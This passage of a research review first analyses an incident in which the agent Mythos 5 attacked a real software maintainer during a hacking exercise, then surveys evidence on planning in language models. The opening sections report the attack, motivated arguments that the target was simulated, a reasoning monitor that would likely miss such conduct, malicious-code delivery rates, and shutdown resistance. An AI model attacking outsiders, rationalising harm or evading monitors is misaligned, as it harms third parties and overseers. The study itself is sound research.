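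Anthropic's own replays of the same incident suggest that timing matters. Infobae reports that when the company edited the agent's notes, before the attack began, to warn that its actions could harm real people, the share of replays in which the agent began the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, evidence that the developers were real made almost no difference.

| Who ran the replays | Point in the run | Change to the agent's notes | Result |
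|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | None | Starts the attack in 83% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Warning about harm to real people | Starts in 13% |
| Anthropic | Attack under way | None | Stops by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic | Attack under way | Evidence that the developers are real | Stops by itself in 5% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | About to submit the code | 16 clarifications about the target | Continues in 25 of 25 |
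| Järviniemi and colleagues | About to submit the code | The same, plus "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continues in 3 of 25 |

Mythos 5 therefore does sometimes respond to information about harm. Its ignorance, or its failure to think about who might be affected, could explain much of why it started, but not why it continued. However, the early warning and the later evidence differed in wording as well as timing, which weakens the comparison. A warning about harm can also act as a hint to stop, much as the sentences in the pricing experiment combined a prediction with an instruction. Inserting the same sentence at both points would show how much of the difference is due to timing.

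Anthropic calls the pattern "momentum". According to Anthropic, after several steps the agent treated the route as already approved because of its own progress notes. If so, deleting the notes' favourable description of the route but keeping the facts should make the agent easier to stop. But the notes can't be the whole cause. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models started the attack in only 0% to 13% of replays from the same point.

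### Calling the attack harmful and continuing it

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 the edited summaries and asked it direct questions instead of letting it act. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, even though it would continue the attack from the same summary if it wasn't asked about it.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often did the same, but Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and mostly disappeared in the others.

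It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong when it carried it out, partly because asking a model about harm directs its attention to harm, and nothing in the task did so. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Researchers could ask Mythos 5 whether the attack would do harm, leave the answer in its context and let it continue. If it then stopped, inattention would explain much of the gap between its answer and its earlier behavior.

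The other reason is that the agent's answers changed as it worked. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn. The further Mythos 5 got, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. An agent that gives the right answer at the start may therefore give a different one by the time it attacks.

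### Bad arguments that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of argument in the answers that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it, which is circular. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake world, even though Mythos 5 was released in June 2026.

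All these bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Mythos 5 also used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They note that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

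The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, good arguments were available for that conclusion but not for the opposite one. A strong habit of assuming that hacking exercises are simulated would also produce this pattern without any motive. Mythos 5 may well have seen many such exercises in training, nearly all with artificial targets.

Researchers could distinguish habit from motive by reversing the agent's incentive. Suppose the rules awarded points only for finding flaws in software that real people use, so that concluding a target was simulated would get in the way of the task. An agent acting from habit should still argue that the target is simulated, while a motivated reasoner should start making bad arguments that it is real.

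The difference also matters to people who monitor agents by reading their reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the agent described its actions as legitimate in its reasoning.

### Which explanations survive

The replays considerably weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked information about its target. The model was probably also able to judge the case, since it did so correctly when asked. The results fit well with both a habit of finishing tasks, rewarded in training, and a tendency to follow its own notes. Role play also remains possible, because every replay was framed as a hacking exercise, in which an agent playing the intruder is supposed to find a way in. Giving the agent the same access and obstacle in an ordinary office job would help test this.

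An agent may have attacked because it correctly recognised that the replays were simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because of this possibility. In a separate set of simulated tests, it concluded in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10% of runs, too few to explain an attack in every replay.

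All the replays of the incident also start from one run, whose history may be unusual. The separate tests help check this by putting eight models into 100 different scenarios where the intended target resisted and an outsider offered a way around that resistance. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, which included the newer Anthropic models, did so in 1% of runs or fewer. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

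The reasons agents gave for stopping are relevant to whether they planned. Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, some of which it had only anticipated, such as being unable to create an account. An agent that drops a route because it expects the route to fail is planning in the sense used here, provided the expectation causes the decision. The original run also suggests planning, since invented supporters are useful only as a step towards getting the code accepted. But the replays changed what the agent read about its victim, not what it expected the victim to do. Adding a note that the maintainer never accepts outside contributions would test the agent's foresight, because a planner should then look for another route.

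### Two alarming runs compared

Telling three models that shutdown took priority ended their resistance, and telling Mythos 5 not to attack prevented the attack in 22 of 25 replays. One could argue from this that the attack, like the resistance to shutdown, was just a misunderstanding of ambiguous instructions.

But the models in the shutdown experiment had conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. A conscientious employee might also have been unsure which came first. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, and its answers show that it could work out that doing so was out of scope, so it had not misunderstood the task.

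This makes the attack harder for a developer to prevent than the resistance to shutdown. A developer who writes a shutdown instruction can also state its priority, but can forbid an attack on a particular maintainer only after foreseeing that the agent might try one.

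## Lookahead written out in a board game, and whether it decides the move

A board game makes it easier to test whether an agent's predictions decide its actions, which the replays of Mythos 5's attack did not test. Agents write out many predictions before each move, so researchers can delete some and see whether the move changes. The researchers who did this were trying to settle an older dispute about whether language models can plan at all.

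### The dispute over whether language models can plan

In automated planning, a branch of computer science, a plan is a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. A standard exercise is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time between stacks and a table. Suppose block C sits on block A, B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first buries A under both blocks. Moving C to the table and then putting A on B means taking A off again to put B on C. The shortest plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, and finding it requires some attention to what each move makes possible.

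In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, based on results from PlanBench, a set of planning problems. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 Blocksworld problems, but none when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names. The new names make no difference to a classical planning program, which searches through possible sequences of actions. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving similar plans from their training text.

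Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. This is a good argument about a model that has to answer at once, but a model that writes a reasoning trace can write more when the problem is harder. The researchers anticipated this reply and objected that asking for steps changes the prompt. That objection matters less now that many models write the steps unprompted.

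Models now do much better on these tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces 360 new problems in eight domains. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. In the updated version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245 problems and the best classical planner solves 234. Gemini still solves 231 when random strings replace the names. GPT-5 drops further, from 205 to 152.

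Some of this could still be recall. In its traces, Gemini recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, for example identifying a grid with boxes to push as the puzzle game Sokoban. But if recognition explained most of its success, the random names should have hurt it more in the four domains it didn't recognise. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognised ones.

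Names chosen to mislead can still cut a model's planning success by over 70%, as Obadinma and Zhu (2026) found in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* when they trained a language model to invent names that make other models fail. Unlike a random string, which gives no hint, a misleading name gives a wrong one, and people would make mistakes with such names too. But in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write programs that solve planning problems, and the models sometimes did better with meaningless symbols such as "p2 o1 o3" than with English words. This is hard to explain if they were retrieving plans by their wording.

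The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a newer benchmark of small turn-based games in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. People could solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up by September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same model at 100%, which it scored with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

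### What a score leaves open

Language models can now solve planning tasks, but a high score doesn't show how a model succeeded. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This method can produce a valid plan of a thousand steps with very little lookahead. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did particularly well in domains with repetitive solutions. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 problems and the best classical planner solved 22.

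The same uncertainty affects ARC-AGI-3. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly relying on recall when they failed. They mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout and other familiar ones and wasted moves on the wrong rules, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on a private collection of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The collection's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre.

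GPT-6 Astra provides better evidence of planning. It wrote ordered lists of future moves in its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be difficult for an agent that relied on trial and error. However, the 96% figure comes from the set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize can't read that reasoning, so it can't check which predictions the actions depended on.

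### Turning a reasoning trace into a tree

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the game four-in-a-row to study models with readable reasoning. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. People have written much less about this game than about chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good moves.

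The researchers had 27 models play each other, four games per pair. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. These produced 9,696 full traces.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree containing every move considered in the trace. Suppose an agent writes that if it plays at (2,4), the opponent can reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and that it could also play at (0,3). The tree's breadth is 2, the number of first moves. Its depth is also 2, because the longest line consists of one move by the agent and one by the opponent. To check the method, a person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same depth as the hand-made ones in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%, and the typical mismatch was a single move.

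The models looked only a short way ahead, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 depending on the model. Earlier research by van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game, with better players looking further.

Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more when Chen and colleagues raised its reasoning effort, which enlarged its trees without changing its weights. The extra reasoning may have helped in other ways, such as by letting the model check where the pieces were.

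When the researchers used search breadth and depth together to predict win rates, breadth helped predict them and depth added nothing. But the analysis covered only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

### Choosing a move from the tree

An agent can write down a line of play without using it to choose its move. To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared the models' moves with those given by several simple rules. Each rule uses a score h(s), which rates a position s by how close each side's pieces are to the centre and how many unblocked lines of two, three or four each side has. A higher score is better for the agent.

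The full-tree rule starts at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best move for itself:

- V(s) = h(s) if the trace goes no further than s
- V(s) = the highest V(s′) if the agent moves next
- V(s) = the lowest V(s′) if the opponent moves next

Here s′ stands for each position that the trace considers after s. This procedure is called minimax. The myopic rule ignores everything after the agent's own first move and uses V(s) = h(s). The discounted rule combines the two. When the opponent moves next, it uses

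V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ · (lowest V(s′)),

and it takes the highest V(s′) instead when the agent moves next. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the later moves count.

Suppose an agent is choosing between moves A and B and has written down two replies to each.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Score right after the move | 5 | 3 |
| Scores after the opponent's two replies | −4 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
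| Value under the myopic rule | 5 | 3 |
| Value under the full-tree rule | −4 | 2 |
| Value under the discounted rule | 5 − 9γ | 3 − γ |

The myopic rule chooses A and the full-tree rule chooses B. The discounted rule chooses A if γ < 0.25 and B if γ > 0.25. An agent that plays A here does so despite having written down the reply that makes A a bad move.

The rules also allow for randomness by making the probability of each move proportional to e^V(s). In the example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives it 0.2%. The researchers could therefore measure how well each rule predicted thousands of actual moves.

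### Which rule fits the moves

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable trees. Only the myopic rule picked the model's move on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule did on 512. The discounted rule fitted best with γ near zero for every model. The myopic rule also did better than one that ignored the trace and scored every legal move, so the candidate moves listed in the traces helped predict the choice. For people, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

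The myopic rule might have fitted better because h(s) was poorly chosen, since its original features came from research on people. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general set of features. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, and γ was zero for 10 of the 13. But γ was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Chen and colleagues call these values small, which seems too dismissive of 0.44, since an agent with that value would choose B in the worked example.

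Incomplete trees may also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good moves might each score 3 right after the agent plays and 1 after the opponent's best reply. If the agent writes out the reply to only one of them, the full-tree rule compares 1 with 3 and selects the move that the agent didn't examine. Agents may well examine their favoured moves more closely, which would lower those moves' scores under this rule. The scoring formula adjusts for whose turn it is, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

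A myopic player can still notice when the opponent has three in a row with an open end, because h(s) can account for the threat without simulating the next move. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games. In four-in-a-row, recognizing such patterns can replace a fair amount of lookahead.

The myopic rule also chooses a move by rating the position that the move would create. If an agent really chooses this way, it is planning in the sense used here, but only one move ahead. The results are therefore evidence against deep planning, but not against planning altogether.

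### Cutting the lookahead out of the trace

To find out which parts of a trace affect the move, Chen and colleagues edited three models' traces and had the models choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by candidate move and depth of lookahead. The researchers always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision, so that a model couldn't just repeat it. Removing only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

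They then removed the branch about the chosen move (all the paragraphs that analysed it) and put some of those paragraphs back. As a control, they did the same with the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen. Each cell shows how often the move changed in the three models.

| Change to the trace | Branch for the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch removed | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
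| Paragraphs that mention only first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies put back as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The text about the chosen move clearly affected the choice, just as the sentences that Fish and colleagues inserted into pricing agents' plans affected prices. But nearly all of the effect came from the paragraphs about first moves. When these were restored, the models rarely chose a different move, even though the text predicting what would happen next was still missing.

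This shows that the models didn't need the written lookahead when they made the final choice. It doesn't show that the lookahead had no influence earlier. Suppose a trace contains these three paragraphs:

1. I could play at (2,4).
2. They would have to block at (2,5), and then I win at (1,3).
3. So (2,4) looks very strong.

The third paragraph mentions only a first move, so the test can put it back while leaving out the second paragraph. The model then reads that (2,4) is very strong and plays there. But that judgment may have been based entirely on the prediction in the second paragraph, so the result doesn't show that the model could have chosen the move without the prediction.

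A better test would stop the trace just before the verdict and let the model write the rest. Some reruns would keep the original prediction, and others would replace it with a false one, such as that the opponent wins at (2,5). If the verdict and the move changed with the prediction, the lookahead would be deciding the move.

A model might also reconstruct the reasoning that the researchers cut. It couldn't do so in writing, because Chen and colleagues ended its reasoning and allowed only 64 more tokens for the answer. But even with the whole branch removed, the three models still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of turns. They may have relied on the opening paragraphs, which often describe threats on the board, or they may have found the move again internally, since a model can plan without writing anything down.

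These results make a written forecast weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in the vending experiment turned out to include a prediction of how its rivals would respond to a price of $2.14, we still wouldn't know whether the prediction led Sol to cut its price.

### One game, and no full traces from closed models

Players who don't look far ahead may do unusually well at four-in-a-row, because so much of the danger is visible on the board. In a market, today's prices don't show that a rival will retaliate tomorrow, so an agent that can't use its own predictions would be at a greater disadvantage. Nobody has yet repeated the pruning test in such a setting.

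The analysis also leaves out the closed models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained with their own methods. The models in the tournament are now old. GPT-5 scored far below today's best models on many tests, and GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models may make more use of what they write. Checking this would require the full traces, which only the developers have.

The lookahead depths reported for people and language models are hard to compare directly because they were measured differently. Chen and colleagues read the models' search trees from their written reasoning, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's trees by fitting a model to their moves. The human figure of 4 to 6 moves can therefore include lookahead that people never put into words, but the language models' figure of 1.78 covers only what they wrote down. Asking people to think aloud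 as they play would give a fairer comparison.

If the models do ignore their deeper predictions, this may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may lose track of the board as it imagines more moves, in which case acting on those predictions could make its play worse. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from a small poker game, where over 47% of the planning steps that language models wrote rested on assumptions they later reversed. Giving the models a correct picture of the board after each imagined move would help test whether the same problem explains their short-sighted play in four-in-a-row. If their predictions then began to affect their choices, the models had probably been ignoring those predictions because they were unreliable.

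### Agents that declare a plan and do something else

In longer tasks, an agent may write a plan at the start that takes dozens of actions to carry out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow such plans in tasks without opponents: doing simulated household chores (ALFWorld), using websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified).

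Each agent first chose one of four planning modes: a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, or a search among several plans. It then wrote a plan and acted one step at a time through an ordinary harness, with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the scorable steps in the declared order, allowing any number of extra actions in between.

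| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software. Agents were much less likely to follow longer plans. In ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven. The accumulation of small errors over more steps can explain only part of this drop. An agent that follows each step with a probability of 0.84 would complete 42% of five-step plans and 30% of seven-step plans.

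The percentages are uncertain because it is hard to say what counts as following a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only weakly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's judgments agreed with theirs about as weakly, at 0.31 and 0.34.

Showing an agent its own plan also did little to improve its results. DeepSeek completed 44% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48% with one. Success rose to 72% when software enforced the mode that DeepSeek had declared. The headline figure of 92% comes from enforcing the structure of the plan but using search for every task, whatever mode the agent had declared. Search carries out several plans and keeps the best result, so this figure overstates what agents gain from keeping to their plans.

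Departing from a plan is often reasonable. In ALFWorld, all three models did better when they could revise their plans after each step than when they had to follow a fixed one. An agent that planned to open the fridge should skip that step if it finds the fridge already open, which fits Bratman's account of plans as partial and filled in along the way. If it skips the step while the fridge is shut, it has probably lost track of the plan. The logs record what each agent had seen before it skipped a step, so Oota and colleagues could count how often each kind of skip occurred.

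## Planning inside the network: evidence from rhymes and grammar

An agent can write a forecast and ignore it, as the four-in-a-row players may have done. It might also plan without writing anything down. Researchers look for unwritten plans by reading and altering a network's internal activity while it produces text. They have mostly studied tasks much simpler than a game or a market, such as rhyming two lines or choosing between "a" and "an".

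Training a network to predict the next token can reward it for looking further ahead, because the next token often depends on a later one. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the article is "an" only because "accountant" starts with a vowel. A network that has already worked out "accountant" will predict "an" better than one that hasn't.

This reward may be weak. "A" is much more common than "an", so a network that always predicts "a" is usually right. In the main phase of training, a network also doesn't have to continue from a wrong "a", because the training text supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, since they then have to continue from their own mistakes.

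### Why reading a future word is not enough

A network processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as which word the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that word.

However, the model may not be using the information that a probe finds about its later outputs. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict the number ten places ahead, but the model doesn't need a plan because it can add 2 each time.

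In one experiment, researchers showed models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe could often predict which of four animals a model would choose from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activations at that token determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other animal. It switched in fewer than 10% of cases and kept its original animal in more than 70%. The probe's success was clearly a poor guide to whether the activations at the last token determined the choice. The model may instead have used activations at earlier tokens, which the researchers left unchanged.

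Probes may also learn things that anyone could infer from the text so far. A reader who has just finished a scene with a quarrel might expect a reconciliation without knowing the author's plans. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, controlled for this in a study of 2,000 stories by four models. They labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall. But only their predictions of the very next event were clearly better than those of predictors that used just the preceding text.

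Jung and colleagues also tried to change the stories by shifting activations in the direction that their probe associated with social events. This changed the proportion of social events in OLMo's stories but gave no comparable control over Gemma's, even though the probes had predicted Gemma's events best.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

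1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept later.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If it already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", it has planned forward. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so there is no reason to think that the model planned backward, choosing the earlier word to fit the later one. In "is an accountant", the noun determines whether "a" or "an" comes before it. Backward planning more closely resembles how a chess player or a seller plans.

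### Changing a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first causal evidence of this kind came from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

A single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, units that are inactive on most text and tend to respond to one thing, such as the word "rabbit". They could then trace which features activated which others on the way to an output, a chain of causes called a circuit. Because a circuit describes the imitation, they checked it by intervening on the original model. Two such interventions are ablation, which sets a feature to zero, and steering, which pushes activations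 towards or away from something.

They gave Claude a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The circuit suggested these steps:

1. At the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "grab it" become active.
2. On the newline token, before Claude has written any of the second line, they activate features for "rabbit" and "habit".
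3. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make "like" more likely.
4. The "rabbit" features also make "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. For example, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison. The "rabbit" representation therefore affected both the last word and the words before it, as the two conditions require.

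Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. This is better evidence of forward planning than of backward planning. After a line about boxes of books, adding "rabbit" produced a line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", where the verbs lead up to the animal. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, adding "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where hardly anything leads up to the colour.

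These examples were chosen from the cases where the method worked. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed some or because Claude does not always plan. Across all kinds of tasks, their circuits gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

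Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The parameters are public, so other researchers can repeat the work.

The main test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

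Another test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters always chose the right verb. Smaller models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". These models could subtract, but either did it too late or didn't use the result when choosing the verb.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". They activated other features that made "an" more likely. To test whether features like those for "accountant" mattered, the researchers set them to zero in cases the models had got right, which made "an" less likely. In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. These changes had little effect on "a", which the models seem to write by default.

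Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, perhaps because the two words often occur together. To test this, they froze all the other features so that only direct effects remained. Boosting the "accountant" features then did harm as often as it helped, so most of their influence must pass through other features.

The second explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so choosing "an" is just starting to write it. This is harder to rule out for articles, but less plausible for the dogs example, because a model has to work out 5 − 4 before it can know whether "is" or "are" comes next.

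The models planned better for some kinds of grammar than others. In Spanish, where "the" is "el" or "la" depending on the noun, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the models had few features for the coming noun. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, similar to "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In a test with only ten sentences, swapping the features for the coming noun produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan separately for each common task rather than learning one general mechanism.

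### Finding the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete 985 couplets and found much less planning. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its circuits usually showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line, which is closer to improvising than to choosing a word in advance and writing towards it.

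To test for forward planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases.

Backward planning was harder to test. The researchers took second lines that the model had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model fill it in. If steering had led the model to write lines that set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered lines. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line.

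The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few circuits contained a feature for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases that suited the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to it.

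### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Two other studies seem to contradict each other. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models and found that only Google's Gemma-3-27B used a representation of the coming rhyme at the newline. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported implicit planning, their term for planning inside the activations, in all 23 models they tested, including some with only a billion parameters.

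Ma and Rui trained probes on the activations at the newline. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then used patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, they had a model complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" and copied in activations from a run in which that line ended in "fear".

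Patching the newline gave the second line the other rhyme in 67% of runs with Gemma-3-27B, but in 7% or fewer with every other model. Patching the last word of the first line had this effect in 75% to 85% of runs with the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui traced most of the newline effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, components that move information between tokens. These five heads carried the rhyme from the last word to the newline.

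An effect at the newline is better evidence that the model prepared early than an effect at "fright". Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is much like replacing the word in the prompt, so even a model that made no plan and looked back for the rhyme only at the last moment would change its rhyme. A newline has no sound, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from elsewhere in the network before the model began the second line.

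However, Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme. Their result shows that Gemma-3-27B meets the condition for forward planning, but it does not show whether the rhyme affected the words before it. They also used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each pair.

Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and used the difference to steer the model. For each model, they chose the layer and position where steering worked best. The best position was usually the last word of the first line. Steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, but their newline results agree with these for every model that both studies tested.

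The main evidence for backward planning in all 23 models comes from another test. Maar and colleagues took the second line of a couplet, deleted its last word, and asked the model to complete it without seeing the first line. One line, "And stood for years, enduring every", originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, it should tend to produce a word with the same sound again. All the models did so more often than chance. When the researchers steered the models towards a new sound, the models reproduced the new rhyme about as often as they reproduced the original rhyme without steering.

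| Study | Where the researchers intervened | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | The newline | The last word and the words leading to it | Both changed in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The end of the first line | The rhyme, and whether the steered line made it easier to find | Forward planning in larger Qwen-3 models, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | The last word and the newline separately | The rhyme | A clear newline effect only in Gemma-3-27B |
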